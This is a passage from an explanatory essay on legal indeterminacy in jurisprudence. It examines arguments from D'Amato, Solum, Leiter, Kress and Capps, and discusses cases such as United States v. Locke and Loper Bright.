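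The appeal to a community only works where the community agrees. Lawyers agree about the Mercedes, but they disagree about whether a user "accesses" Amazon's computers when an AI agent does the browsing, so shared practice does not settle that question. However, this is an ordinary disagreement about how far a word extends, and people can recognize it without Wittgenstein's argument.

### D'Amato and the giraffe

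Anthony D'Amato, a law professor at Northwestern University, brought Kripke's argument into the legal debate in 1990. Pannier (2000), in *D'Amato, Kripke, and Legal Indeterminacy*, reconstructs his reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Either formalism or the strong thesis is true.
2. If formalism is true, every word has a core meaning that nobody can reasonably dispute.
3. It is false that every word has such a core meaning.
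4. So formalism is false, and the strong thesis is true.

"Formalism" here means only the denial of the strong thesis, which makes the first step true by definition. A formalist in this sense need not believe that judges can deduce every outcome, only that at least one result would be legally wrong, and that belief does not require every word to have a core meaning. Pannier therefore weakens the second step, so that formalism requires only that some general terms have clear instances, though he suspects that "awesome" has none. This makes the third step much harder to defend, because D'Amato now has to show that no general term has a clear instance.

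D'Amato gives six arguments for the third step, and Pannier answers the one that relies on Kripke. He imagines a woman in her living room who looks at her hand and calls it a human hand. A sceptic suggests that her phrase "human hand" has always meant a human hand, except in that room at that moment, when it means a giraffe. There is no giraffe in the room, so she has supposedly made a mistake.

Pannier grants that anyone can reinterpret the words of the speaker's past statements in this way, but denies that this gives her a reason to take back what she said. Besides the words, she remembers applying the phrase to hands because they were hands, and understanding that it would apply to similar things in future. Pannier also points out that the sceptic relies on the usual meanings of "giraffe" and "living room" to show that she was wrong.

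A sceptic would say that the appeal to memory begs the question, since what she meant on those earlier occasions is what is in dispute. Pannier can answer this only by relying on his view that hands share a real property which minds can recognize and words can name, and many philosophers would reject that view. His stronger point is that Kripke's sceptical argument, as he reads it, concludes that using language is impossible, which nobody can assert without using language. The argument has therefore probably gone wrong somewhere, even if we can't agree where.

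### From one doubtful context to all of them

D'Amato (1991), in *Counterintuitive Consequences of "Plain Meaning"*, presents a version closer to what lawyers do. It can be unclear how to apply even a rule that seems simple, such as the rule that drivers must stop at a red light. Thousands of drivers stop, but one of them may have been rushing a sick child to hospital, and perhaps should not have stopped. The light might be bright orange, the vehicle might be a motorized wheelchair, or the light might change when the driver is halfway across the junction.

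D'Amato says that someone can invent a context like this for any rule an opponent puts forward. He compares the method to Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain all the real numbers between two others, which works by constructing a number missing from any list offered. He then argues that since nobody can say exactly when plain meaning works and when it fails, we can never tell that it is working, and judges have to look to justice instead.

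That argument runs together two claims:

- For every rule, there is some context in which its application is doubtful.
- For every rule, its application is doubtful in every context.

The wheelchair and sick child examples support only the claim about some contexts, while the strong thesis needs at least the claim about every context. Our inability to draw an exact line doesn't establish the broader claim. Nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, but one grain is clearly not a heap. Cantor's proof doesn't establish the broader claim either, because finding a number that is missing from a list casts no doubt on the numbers that are on it.

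D'Amato's better argument is that a rule may look clear only because nobody has had a financial reason to attack it. A driver accused of going through a stop sign may face a fine of $25, and hardly anyone would pay a lawyer to contest that. If the same driver hit someone, a claim for $250,000 might depend on the same alleged violation, and both sides would hire lawyers. D'Amato is right that the absence of disputes doesn't prove the law is clear. Still, many of the arguments in the larger case would be about whether the car stopped, not about what "stop" means.

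His example of an expensive dispute about wording is *United States v. Locke* (1985). A federal statute required anyone with a mining claim on public land to file a notice each year "prior to December 31". The Lockes, whose claim had produced gravel and building materials worth several million dollars, asked a government office, which told them to file on or before December 31. They filed on December 31, and the Supreme Court held that they were a day late and had lost the claim.

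D'Amato offers the case as a warning about plain meaning, and the result does look unjust. But it is strange evidence that words fail to constrain judges, because the majority enforced the ordinary meaning of a short phrase despite the sum at stake, the official advice and the lack of any obvious reason to exclude the last day of the year. Not every judge agreed, though. The trial court had ruled for the Lockes, and Justice Stevens dissented.

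D'Amato's final claim that communication is indeterminate is fairly modest. He means that we can never be certain a listener has understood exactly what the speaker intended, and he accepts that communication works for most practical purposes. Hegland (1991), in *Indeterminacy: I Hardly Knew Thee*, quotes him as saying that lawyers can predict how judges will probably decide, and that otherwise "we would have chaos, not law".

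Hegland also borrows an idea from his opponent, D'Amato, who had suggested that the words of a law help judges by calling similar situations to mind. Hegland replies that all words work like this, and that they constrain us because different people call similar things to mind. Two people who grew up with different dogs can still agree about the next dog they meet. If one hunter shouts a word meaning "rabbit" and another takes it to mean "undetached rabbit part", they will still hunt the same animal. People's ideas of reasonableness may vary more than their ideas of rabbits, but small differences in understanding do not make Ben guilty of monopolizing trade.

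### What a proof about rules would establish

Pi gives a more ambitious version in *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules*, which presents one theorem that examples cannot determine a legal rule and another that wording cannot. Since precedents are examples and statutes are wording, Pi concludes that neither can limit which outcomes are legally correct in any dispute.

Speeding cases illustrate the claim about examples. Suppose courts have fined drivers for going 70, 80 and 90 miles an hour and acquitted a driver who was going 50. Those decisions are consistent with a limit of 55, a limit of 65, or a limit of 55 that exempts whoever appears in court next. Another decision would rule out some possible rules, but infinitely many others would remain. The blue Mercedes illustrates the claim about wording.

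If both theorems are correct, texts and decisions settle nothing without facts about the people who read them. Few lawyers have a reason to deny this. Leiter also counts legitimate methods of interpreting the sources among the law's reasons, and a proof about the sources alone would not apply to those methods. A sceptic could reply that people teach methods of interpretation through words and examples too, so the same problem returns. That's true, but Kripke's answer is that at some point training ends and people respond in the same way.

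Pi also infers that any patterns in judges' decisions must have causes outside the law, and considers evolutionary pressures, economic rationality, interest-group politics and social conditioning. How much this reduces the law's role depends on what we count as law. Law schools condition their students to read "motor vehicle" as including a Mercedes on any day of the week. We could call this social conditioning, but it is also how the traffic code comes to affect judges' decisions, so it would be odd to treat it as a competing explanation.

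Silk gives another reason for caution. He distinguishes the conventional meaning of words from the content of the law and from the norms that judges follow when they interpret it, and he argues that theories of vagueness have fewer consequences for law than people often think. Capps (2025), in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, goes much further, and tentatively concludes that even vagueness, ambiguity and contradiction never force a judge to decide on grounds outside the law. Capps acknowledges that most legal scholars disagree, but one can agree with them and still think that uncertainty about what a law's words mean is not enough to show that it is uncertain who should win a case.

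### Contradictions in liberal society

Some critical scholars drew on deconstruction, the French philosopher Jacques Derrida's way of reading texts for their internal tensions. Gary Peller argued that legal doctrine guarantees people both freedom to act and security from others' actions. Any right to be free from regulation therefore violates someone else's right to be free from harm, and the rules don't determine which should prevail. On this view, the law is indeterminate because it repeats a contradiction in liberal society.

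Dworkin's reply that competing principles need not contradict each other applies here too. A woman's freedom to practise the trumpet at home conflicts with her neighbour's wish to sleep, but the law can let her play until eleven at night. Solum adds that a deconstructionist who found real contradictions in some doctrines would still have to show that even the easiest cases are indeterminate, and that a conflict between self and others makes them so. He finds that nobody has shown either.

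Clare Dalton noticed that people can often predict how a case will come out, which is another problem for the claim that doctrine is indeterminate. She had argued that the oppositions in contract law also run through the rest of our culture, so shared cultural values should be just as indeterminate as doctrine and could not explain why cases are predictable. She concluded that scholars had to look for some other explanation, but in Solum's view she never supplied one.

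### Predictable, but not because of law

Joseph Singer had proposed an explanation the year before, in a passage that Solum quotes. Singer distinguishes indeterminate arguments from arbitrary choices. Judges' decisions may follow predictable patterns even if their stated reasons do not determine the results. To predict a decision, we need to know its context, including the institution, the community's customs, and the judge's role and ideology. For example, a judge in a trading town may reliably uphold the local merchants' usual practice and then find a legal rule to justify it.

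Solum classes the argument from hidden causes as epiphenomenalism, the view that legal doctrine accompanies decisions without causing them. A falling barometer predicts a storm but does not cause it, because low air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather. According to epiphenomenalists, a statute and the rulings that match it are related in the same way, and both are produced by something else, such as the interests of merchants.

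For this to work, the cause has to bypass the law. If merchants persuade the legislature to pass a statute and judges then follow the statute, the merchants have caused the rulings by means of the law. Solum puts the burden on Singer because there is a simple alternative: judges look at the law, see that it rules out some results, and choose from the rest. Anyone who rejects this needs to offer another mechanism, and to explain why so many judges report that the law limits them. He considers three possibilities:

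- **Intentional:** Judges ignore the rules, decide by ideology, and add legal reasons afterwards. Some judges surely do this. But the strong thesis is about all cases, and judges surely follow the rules at least sometimes, especially when they don't care who wins.
- **Subintentional:** Some psychological mechanism makes judges believe that they are following the rules when other factors account for their decisions. Critical scholars hinted at this when they wrote about ideology, but did little to develop it.
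- **Supraintentional:** Predictable results emerge from many separate decisions without anyone intending them, much as traffic jams do. Solum knew of no critical scholar who had attempted such an explanation.

This is a good reason to prefer the simple account, but it does not refute the alternative. Solum was writing in 1987, and a mechanism can exist before anyone has described it. Critical scholars faced a larger difficulty, because many of them thought law did have effects. Duncan Kennedy denied that law was "just the tail of the dog" and held that legal rules help to determine who has power, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that doctrine has no causal role.

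Critical scholars often claimed the legal realists as allies, but *Rethinking Legal Realism* (Leiter, 1997) finds the realists more moderate. They held that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and produce the legal justification later. But most did not think judges simply follow their personal tastes, and they did not generally think the law was indeterminate in every case. They were mainly interested in disputes that reached the courts, especially the appeal courts. Underhill Moore, who studied commercial banking, probably came closest to epiphenomenalism. According to Leiter, he often seemed to think legal reasons had no causal effect.

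### Failing to justify and failing to cause

Leiter separates two questions that much of this debate had mixed together. The law is rationally determinate when, as Leiter (2010), in *Legal Formalism and Legal Realism*, puts it, the legitimate legal reasons justify "one and only one outcome". It is causally determinate when those reasons, together with background conditions such as a competent and honest judge, bring the outcome about. The law can succeed or fail in either respect separately, as the traffic code illustrates:

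| | The code helps cause the ruling | The code plays no part in causing it |
|---|---|---|
| **It justifies only one ruling** (the Mercedes) | The judge reads the code and fines the driver | The judge fines the driver out of dislike for rich people |
| **It justifies either ruling** (the motorized wheelchair) | The judge always follows the dictionary, looks up "vehicle" and imposes a fine | The judge lets the driver go because her brother uses a wheelchair |

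In the top right corner, the judge imposes the only fine on the driver that the law allows, but the law did not cause that decision. In the bottom left corner, the code helped cause the fine, but another judge could have acquitted the driver on equally good legal grounds.

Once we separate these questions, Singer's explanation no longer looks like a defence of the strong thesis, which is a claim about what the law justifies. Even if ideology caused every judicial decision, convicting Ben under the antitrust laws would still be legally wrong. Singer's theory would only mean that he escaped conviction for some other reason.

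The distinction also exposes a gap in Pi's inference from the limits of legal rules to causes outside the law. A statute that does not single out one result as justified may still help cause the result a judge reaches, as the code does when the judge with the dictionary decides the wheelchair case. A causal gap in the law does not make results random either. Leiter notes that outcomes may be causally determinate even when legal reasons do not determine them, since psychological or social facts can supply the remaining causes. An agent could therefore forecast a court's rulings accurately even if the law explained none of them.

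### Why accurate forecasts do not settle the cause

Suppose a lawyer correctly predicts 95 of the next 100 rulings in speeding cases. The judges may be applying the speed limit, or they may share a view about how fast is too fast with the lawyer and the legislators who set the limit, because they all grew up in the same society. Both explanations predict the same rulings, so more accurate predictions would not help us choose between them. The problem is worst where the law matches what nearly everyone believes. For example, courts reliably convict people who have clearly committed murder, but this reveals little about whether the judges are following the statute or their consciences.

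Cases that never reach court are also hard to interpret, because the absence of a lawsuit doesn't show that the law was clear. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that people mainly litigate disputes whose outcomes they cannot predict. Leiter points out that, on their account, a prediction could rest on precedent or equally on the known racial prejudice of a judge or jury. A plaintiff who expects a hostile jury may therefore drop a claim that the law plainly supports.

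To separate the two causes, we would change the law and keep the people the same. Suppose a state raises its speed limit from 55 to 65 on July 1. Judges fine drivers for going 60 in June, and the same judges acquit drivers for going 60 in July. A shared attitude to speed might have led to the new limit, but it would not normally change on the same day as the limit. If the judges kept fining drivers for going 60 in July, Singer's explanation would look much better.

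Real courts seldom provide such a clean comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy* describes how social scientists instead build models to estimate how much law and other factors, such as political ideology, each contribute to judges' decisions. These researchers generally count only things like statutes and earlier rulings as law, though some include methods of interpretation. Law will seem to explain less if they count a judge's training in how to read statutes as social background rather than as part of the law.

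Shared background is an alternative to law as an explanation of a ruling only if it would have led to the same ruling under a different text. The mining case suggests that sometimes it would not. Common sense and the government's own advice both favoured the Lockes, but they lost because the statute said "prior to". If Congress had written "on or before", the same justices would almost certainly have let them keep their claim.

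## Weaker claims: some cases have no answer, or none that can be known

Most people who reject the strong thesis still think that the law leaves some cases open. They disagree about which cases those are and how much it matters. Ben's afternoon at the beach refutes a claim about every case but not a claim about some cases, so the weaker versions need other tests. Four of them come up most often:

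- The litigated-case thesis: in most cases that reach a court, more than one result fits the legal materials.
- The important-case thesis: in every important case, more than one result fits them.
- The changeable-law thesis: the law settles some cases, but only while social conditions last, and the results could flip if politics changed.
- Epistemic indeterminacy: the law has a right answer, but nobody can be justified in saying which it is.

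### Cases that reach a court

In a 1989 article that he later shortened for Leyh's *Legal Hermeneutics* (1992), the legal philosopher Ken Kress showed that the plausibility and significance of an indeterminacy claim depend on the range of cases it covers. A critic could mean a few controversial cases before the highest courts, every case before those courts, all appeals, all trials, all lawsuits (including those that settle), or everything anyone does. The claim gets less plausible as the range grows. Few people, Kress wrote, would believe that he had committed assault and battery on Ronald Reagan by writing his previous sentence, but many are convinced that earlier law did not dictate the Supreme Court's decisions on abortion. A very narrow claim is easy to believe but not very significant.

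The litigated-case thesis falls in the middle of this range, and Mark Tushnet defended an extreme form of it. He wrote that in an interesting case "any reasonably skilled lawyer can reach whatever result he or she wants", and suggested that a case is interesting if some lawyer finds it worth pursuing. Solum replied that plaintiffs' lawyers often start lawsuits they are certain to win, and that defendants resist some of these only to gain time. Suppose a supplier sues a customer over an unpaid bill for $50,000. The customer has no defence but fights the suit because it will not have the cash until spring. A lawyer found this case worth pursuing even though the law already determines that the supplier should win.

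This refutes a claim about all lawsuits but not a claim about most of them. Supporters of the weaker claim can appeal to Priest and Klein's argument that people mainly litigate disputes whose outcomes they cannot predict. Leiter quotes Karl Llewellyn's remark that courts typically deal with "disputes self-selected for their toughness".

But the outcome of a dispute can be hard to predict even when the law is clear. Two drivers may agree that red means stop and disagree about whether the light was red. Leiter notes that people may also go to trial over a clear rule because they can't tell whether a biased jury will follow it. So even a perfect count of the lawsuits whose outcomes nobody could predict would not show how many of them the law left open.

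The thesis is more plausible for higher courts. Solum observes that parties do not appeal most cases that go to trial, and that courts resolve most appeals without publishing a decision. Lower courts handle "a steady diet of 'easy' cases" and cannot change the doctrine they apply. The US Supreme Court can change doctrine, and it chooses most of the cases it hears.

Leiter similarly restricts the legal realists' claim, mostly to cases on appeal. The realists' central argument was that lawyers have legitimate but conflicting ways of reading the same source. In 1950 Llewellyn published a list of paired maxims for interpreting statutes. Under one maxim, for example, judges may not go beyond a statute's text, but under its partner they may do so to achieve the statute's purpose. The legal philosopher Leslie Green asked how such an argument could be limited to appeals. If judges can always choose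 between the maxims, every traffic case should be open as well.

Leiter answers, in *How to Cabin the Realist Indeterminacy Thesis* on the blog Leiter Reports, that a way of reading the law is legitimate only if lawyers and judges actually accept it. Where the law is open then becomes an empirical question, and he says the realists had extensive evidence, from many areas of law, that it is open mostly on appeal. No traffic court accepts an argument from purpose that lets a blue Mercedes through a red light. This is a good answer, but it makes the limits on legitimate readings depend on lawyers' habits. If traffic courts began to accept ingenious arguments about purpose, traffic cases would become open too, even if the traffic code stayed the same.

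The percentage of cases that have no answer, or none that can be known, depends on what counts as a case. Someone who counts only appeals will get a much higher figure than someone who also counts shoppers who pay at the till because the law plainly requires it.

### Cases that matter

The important-case thesis would be nearly as forceful as the strong thesis, since the only easy cases would be trivial. David Kairys, a critical legal scholar, defended a version of it. He said legal norms do not logically lead to particular results in "most important or difficult issues", though he accepted that some areas of law are fairly clear and predictable.

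Solum asks what Kairys means by "important" and "difficult". If a case is difficult because the law does not settle it, the thesis is only that unsettled cases are unsettled. The thesis is also circular if an important case is one that raises a question no court has answered before. If Kairys instead means cases that greatly affect people's lives, the thesis is false. For example, when a family is a year behind on its mortgage and has no legal defence, the law clearly allows the bank to take its home, even though few lawsuits will matter more to the family.

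Tushnet suggested that every case the Supreme Court decides is interesting by any reasonable standard. Solum considers this circular as well, since the Court chooses cases partly because the law leaves them open. It usually declines to hear a case if the law is clear. If a lower court has plainly got such a case wrong and the justices feel strongly enough, they reverse the decision by a summary procedure.

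The charge of circularity is fair against Kairys but too strong against Tushnet. Whether the Supreme Court's cases are open is an empirical question, since someone could read its decisions and find that it had spent years on easy cases. Most of its cases are hard because of how the Court selects them, so they tell us little about law in general. They still deserve attention, because a single ruling on abortion affects far more people than a ruling on an unpaid bill.

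Solum claims only that critical scholars had not supplied a good definition of importance, not that none exists. His objection would not apply to the looser claim that political controversies reach the Supreme Court unsettled more often than commercial disputes do. That claim is plausible, but it is about how often the law is unsettled, so examples alone cannot establish it.

### Results that politics could reverse

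Robert Gordon, a legal historian and critical scholar, thought that the argument from easy cases misunderstood his colleagues. They accepted that rules lead to predictable results but denied that these results are "necessary consequences of the adoption of a given regime of rules". The same rules could have produced different conventions and the opposite results, and may still do so after "a shift in the direction of political winds". Joseph Singer and Charles Yablon endorsed this account. Duncan Kennedy likewise wrote that people do apply rules, but that this is "never something that has to happen".

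Whether Gordon is right depends on what "could" means. Solum distinguishes four grades of possibility, using the philosophical idea of a possible world, a complete way things might have been. Each row of the table adds a restriction to those above it and describes a world of that kind in which a driver who ran a red light escapes a fine.

| Grade | Which worlds it allows | How the driver escapes a fine |
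|---|---|---|
| Logical | Any world without a contradiction | Cars pass through one another, so nobody enforces red lights |
| Physical | Worlds that also obey the laws of science | Every judge wakes up one day reading "stop" as "go" |
| Social | Worlds where people and communities also behave in humanly possible ways | The country chose red for "go" a century ago |
| Practical | Future states of our own world that are likely enough to affect what people do | Courts begin to excuse drivers who are rushing a child to hospital |

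If Gordon means any of the first three grades, his thesis may well be true, but it is trivial. Solum says we could imagine a world so different from ours that his own article violates the securities laws, but nobody needs to plan for that possibility. He makes the same objection to Gary Peller's suggestion that "thirty-five" in the Constitution might have stood for a level of maturity. The drafters could have used the number that way, but there is no evidence that they did. A practically possible world must share our history up to the present, and in our history the drafters apparently meant years.

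Solum answers Peller a little too quickly. A future court might read the clause as being about maturity, whatever the drafters meant. Solum replies that a judge who did this for policy reasons would be ignoring the law's own standards, which require her decision to be consistent with legal doctrine. But Gordon could say that those standards are also conventions that might change. His thesis would then depend on a prediction about lawyers, and nothing suggests that they are about to abandon the ordinary meaning of numbers.

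If Gordon means the practical grade, the thesis matters and is true of some cases. In 1984 the Supreme Court held in *Chevron* that judges should accept a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Trial judges still had to follow that rule in 2023. In June 2024, after President Trump had appointed three justices, the Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The majority relied mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which had been in force since 1946.

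Even this example does not show that the law was open in 2023. Decided cases are part of the legal materials, so the Court changed those materials when it overruled *Chevron*, much as a legislature does when it amends a statute. A trial judge who ignored *Chevron* a year earlier would have made a legal mistake. The example does support a narrower version of Gordon's thesis, about the justices, who could overrule the precedent without a new law from Congress. How far the thesis extends beyond such cases depends, as Solum says, on how many results a realistic change in politics would reverse, and such a change probably would not reverse the fine for running a red light.

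### Kress on the duty to obey

Kress accepted that the law leaves some cases open, but thought indeterminacy is at most moderate. He found the critical scholars' arguments for anything more radical unpersuasive. In his view, lawyers share meanings and practices that rule out most results, even if they do not always leave exactly one. He was also sympathetic to the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's claim that a society whose law was pervasively indeterminate would have no legal system. H. L. A. Hart, the leading legal philosopher of the previous generation, had recognized moderate indeterminacy before critical legal studies did, writing of a "penumbra of uncertainty" around the clear uses of a legal term.

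Kress argued that people care about indeterminacy because they care about legitimacy. He calls a judicial decision legitimate if it gives citizens a moral obligation to obey it, though other considerations may outweigh that obligation. Whether citizens believe that courts deserve obedience is a separate question for sociologists. Singer had argued that defenders of the rule of law want enough determinacy to restrain judges, but not so much that the law becomes unjust. For example, a legal system whose only rule was that the plaintiff always loses would be completely determinate but unjust. Singer said that no legal system has ever been determinate enough by the defenders' own standards.

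Kress reconstructs the theory under attack as follows:

1. Citizens have consented to the rules that the legislature enacts, so they must obey them.
2. When judges apply those rules, citizens must obey the judges' decisions too.
3. Judges always apply those rules, apart from filling in small details.
4. So citizens must obey judicial decisions.

Critical scholars attack the third step, but Kress thinks the argument fails at the first, because hardly anyone has consented to the state. If the legislature's rules do not bind people through consent, whether judges follow them makes no difference to this argument. He calls the critics "insufficiently radical" for accepting consent for the sake of argument.

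The failure of this argument does not show that courts are legitimate. Political philosophers have proposed other grounds for a duty to obey the law. Kress accepts what he calls the new orthodoxy, that none of them binds every citizen to every law. Each may still bind some people to some laws, so he asks whether each one creates a duty at all and, if so, whether that duty disappears when the law is unclear.

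Consent does bind some people, such as immigrants who swear allegiance when they become citizens. But they have most likely accepted the government as a whole, including courts that sometimes have to decide open cases. Some philosophers hold that everyone consents tacitly by living in a country. Kress objects that resident revolutionaries plainly do not, and he quotes David Hume's comparison with a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the ocean. The man's staying aboard is not free consent to the captain's authority. A foreign visitor may consent tacitly at the border, but that consent covers the unclear laws along with the clear ones.

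The principle of fair play requires people who willingly accept the benefits of a cooperative scheme to accept its burdens too. Suppose farmers share an irrigation channel and have an arbitrator settle their disputes. A farmer who has taken the water for years can't reject an unfavourable ruling just because the written rules didn't cover a drought. Kress adds that the outcome must not be excessively unjust.

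Another ground is a duty to support just institutions. Critical scholars would reply that unclear law is unjust, because judges use it as a cover for favouring the powerful. Kress answers that the injustice then lies in the favouritism, and that justice sometimes needs unclear law because judges must have room to deal fairly with exceptional cases. He is right, but he may understate the connection between unclear law and favouritism, since a judge who wants to favour a friend can do so more easily when the law would support either decision.

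Kress also considers the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, on which an authority is legitimate for someone who would better follow the reasons that apply to him by obeying its directives than by relying on his own judgment. Kress argues that unclear law may even strengthen the courts' authority on this account, because judges are impartial, trained and experienced. He makes an exception for people who are worse than judges at working out what to do where the law is clear, but better where it is not. The exception may be larger than he thought, because legal training is most useful where there is law to apply. If a statute leaves open how many herring a fleet may catch, a marine biologist will probably give a better answer than a judge.

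Two of the remaining grounds for a duty to obey the law give him little difficulty. Ronald Dworkin derived obligations from membership in a community. On that view, disagreement about the law gives members something to discuss, unless the community has broken down too far for discussion to succeed. Gratitude to the state is too weak on its own to create a duty to obey.

Jeremy Bentham's view is harder for Kress to answer, because Bentham thought the purpose of law was to settle people's expectations, and unclear law fails to do that. Kress replies that flexibility has benefits which may outweigh the loss, and that lawyers would sometimes give mistaken advice even if the law were perfectly clear. People can also find out where the doubtful areas are: "We may be certain that here the law is uncertain." That helps a company that can stay well away from them, but not the two sides of the Amazon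 dispute, whose business lies inside one.

Kress cautiously concludes that determinacy is only rarely necessary for legitimacy. His case is persuasive, but most of it is about why people should obey a court after it has ruled, and people also have to act before then. As Dorf (2003) puts it in *Legal Indeterminacy and Institutional Design*, a rule cannot guide people as the rule of law seems to require if they must deliberate about what it means before they can apply it. The loser of an open case may also have to pay damages for breaching a duty that no one could have identified in advance, and a duty to comply with the judgment does not make that fair.

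Kress thinks we should ask why the law is unclear in each case rather than condemn unclear law in general. The law of negligence requires "due care", for example, because no legislature can foresee every kind of accident. In other cases, no authority may have had occasion to settle the point yet, or vague wording may suit officials who want to act arbitrarily. Dorf goes further and argues that theorists should help design courts and agencies that reduce the uncertainty. He complains that Hart's followers and Dworkin both claim the unclear part of the law is small but propose no way to make it smaller.

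### No answer, or one that nobody can know

Leiter cites another article by Kress, *A Preface to Epistemological Indeterminacy* (1990), for the distinction between metaphysical indeterminacy, where the law has no single right answer, and epistemological indeterminacy, where nobody can be justified in saying which answer is right. Suppose a contract gives the buyer of some boots "a reasonable time" to return them. One day is clearly reasonable, and ten years is not. If the buyer returns the boots after seven weeks, there may be no fact about whether she is in time, or there may be a last permissible day that nobody can identify.

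Both differ from ordinary ignorance. A homeowner who does not know whether he may build a shed can ask a lawyer, who may find the answer in an hour. If a case is epistemically indeterminate, even the best lawyer with unlimited time could not know the answer. On a strict reading, such cases may be fairly rare, because lawyers often have some justification for preferring one answer. A lawyer who has read a dozen similar cases may reasonably be 70 percent confident that seven weeks is too long, even though she could not defend a claim to know it.

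Leiter thinks that a truly easy case must be determinate in both ways, so the law must have one answer and we must be able to justify saying which it is. Reliable prediction also requires both. If the contract sets a last day for returning the boots but nobody can discover it, the buyer is no better off than if the contract set no last day.

The two kinds of indeterminacy are hard to tell apart from outside because competent lawyers disagree in both. If the law has no answer, a judge who rules for the buyer and a judge who rules for the shop have both decided within the law. But if there is an answer that nobody can know, one of them has made a legal mistake, though no one can show which. In 2024 this distinction became part of an argument over which branch of the US government should decide such cases.

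### *Loper Bright* and the single best meaning

*Loper Bright* arose because a federal agency made Atlantic herring boat owners pay up to about $710 a day for required observers. The fisheries statute allowed the agency to place observers on boats. It required owners to pay for them in a few other settings, but did not specify who would pay in this one. An appeals court found the statute unclear and upheld the agency's rule under *Chevron*.

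The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan argued that deferring to an agency does not breach this requirement where "Congress's instructions have run out", because the remaining choice is more about policy than law. The majority denied that the instructions ever run out. It wrote that every statute, however impenetrable, must "have a single, best meaning", so its interpretation is always a question of law that judges must answer for themselves.

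The majority did not need to claim that every statute has one best meaning. Congress could have wanted judges to make the final choice even if some statutes fit two readings equally well. Kagan's premise that the law sometimes gives no answer does not settle the dispute either, because someone still has to decide who fills the gap. The Court also sent the herring case back without deciding whether the boat owners had to pay, so they still did not know what the statute meant, even though the majority thought it had one best meaning.

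The claim that a best meaning always exists is easier to accept if the arguments for each reading add up on a single scale, because exact ties would then be very rare. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), Justice Neil Gorsuch dismissed the possibility of two equally persuasive readings as "fantasy". The claim is harder to accept if the text favours one reading, the purpose favours another, and no rule fixes how much each should count. Neither reading is then better overall, but they are not exactly equal either.

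Dworkin looked to morality for the missing measure. He held that moral principles are part of the law, and that the right answer to a hard case is the one that follows from the best moral justification of the legal record as a whole. One of his examples is *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a young man who had poisoned his grandfather claimed his inheritance under the will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but New York's highest court refused the claim on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong.

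Dworkin considered this a decision according to law, and he thought the same method gives nearly every case a right answer. But that answer can be hard to know. Leiter observes that the more we add to the law beyond a minimal set of sources, the more people can dispute which outcome is correct. Dworkin's method might therefore remove metaphysical indeterminacy but leave much epistemic indeterminacy.

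### Capps's defence of formalism

Capps reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Dworkin's moral principles. He accepts that law is basically a complex social practice, and he defends what he calls "formalism", the view that American law directs the judge to one outcome in all or nearly all cases. Legal academics tend to be dismissive of this view. When Sonia Sotomayor said at her 2009 Senate confirmation hearing that the law compels conclusions even in hard cases, the law professor Louis Michael Seidman said he was "disgusted". Capps is not as sure that formalism is true as he is that its critics have not worked through the philosophical questions it depends on.

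His thesis covers only who wins and rulings on the parties' legal rights, not scheduling or the choice of remedy. A judge who convicts someone can combine prison, fines, probation and community service in many ways, and several combinations may be equally good. This narrower scope makes the thesis easier to defend than the claim that every case is determinate in Solum's sense, under which a judge could issue only one order.

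Capps examines each alleged source of gaps in the law. For ambiguity, he distinguishes what a sentence means from what a speaker means by it. Someone who says the weather is pleasant while standing in a downpour means the opposite, and listeners understand this because they assume that people do not say obviously false things without a reason. He thinks the content of a statute is, by default, what the legislature communicated by it, so an ambiguous word need not make the law ambiguous. If a statute forbids fishing "from the bank", for example, the legislature clearly meant a riverbank and not a financial institution.

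To account for vagueness, Capps uses epistemicism, the view that vague words have sharp boundaries which we cannot locate. Suppose that burglary carries a longer sentence if it happens at "night". An epistemicist would say there is a last moment of evening when a burglar would get the shorter sentence, although nobody can know when it is. Most people find this hard to believe, since nobody chose such a moment. Defenders such as Timothy Williamson reply that the whole pattern of how people use a word can fix its boundary without anyone choosing it or being able to work it out. If they are right, a vague statute still has an answer for every burglary, but near the boundary nobody can know it.

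Capps relies on closure rules, which are default rules that apply when the law is silent. In criminal law, for example, conduct is legal unless some law prohibits it. Such a rule can settle a great many cases at once, including many that look like gaps to someone reading a single statute. The herring case is less straightforward because the statute's silence leads to a dispute about which of two defaults applies. One is that an agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, which favours the boat owners. The other is that businesses normally bear the cost of complying with a valid regulation, which favours the agency.

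When two rules contradict each other, Capps says, American law has priority rules that limit or cancel one of them. The Constitution prevails over a statute, for instance, and a later statute usually prevails over an earlier one. Priority rules can also conflict. A specific statute normally prevails over a general one, but the general one may be more recent, in which case courts by convention usually let the earlier, specific statute stand. A formalist can keep adding rules of this kind as long as lawyers accept them. Llewellyn's paired maxims are a problem for formalism because it is often unclear which maxim in a pair takes priority.

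The remaining issue is uncertainty, for which Capps sets a demanding standard. On his account, the law "directs" a judge to an outcome only if a competent judge can follow the rules that lead to it. His contrasting example is an instruction to guess which number between one and twenty a random-number generator has picked, which has a correct answer but does not direct anyone to it. Capps argues that judges can meet the standard by estimating. He suggests that if a judge imposes a prison sentence, the law requires her to aim for its optimal length, even though she cannot hope to hit it exactly.

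Estimating a criminal sentence is like estimating the number of sweets in a jar. Nobody gets the exact figure, but evidence makes some answers much better than others. The comparison works less well when the answer must be yes or no and the case lies close to a boundary nobody can locate. If a burglar broke in at dusk and every consideration is evenly balanced, the judge has no evidence to estimate from and is left with the random-number generator. A default rule might help her, such as the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, but courts disagree about how much doubt triggers it. Capps allows for a few exceptions when he says "all or nearly all" cases, so his claim depends on how common such cases are.

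In *Lawfinding's Dilemma*, Diamond argues that two of the Supreme Court's views about judging cannot both be true. The Court presents judges as neutral because they only find the law, and it also suggests that there is almost always law to find. If finding law is like dating a painting, judges use shared criteria to look for facts that anyone could check. This can be politically neutral, but there is no law to find wherever judges lack shared criteria. If judges instead look for whatever makes the law most coherent as a whole, they can find law in nearly every case, but only by relying on their own moral and political judgment.

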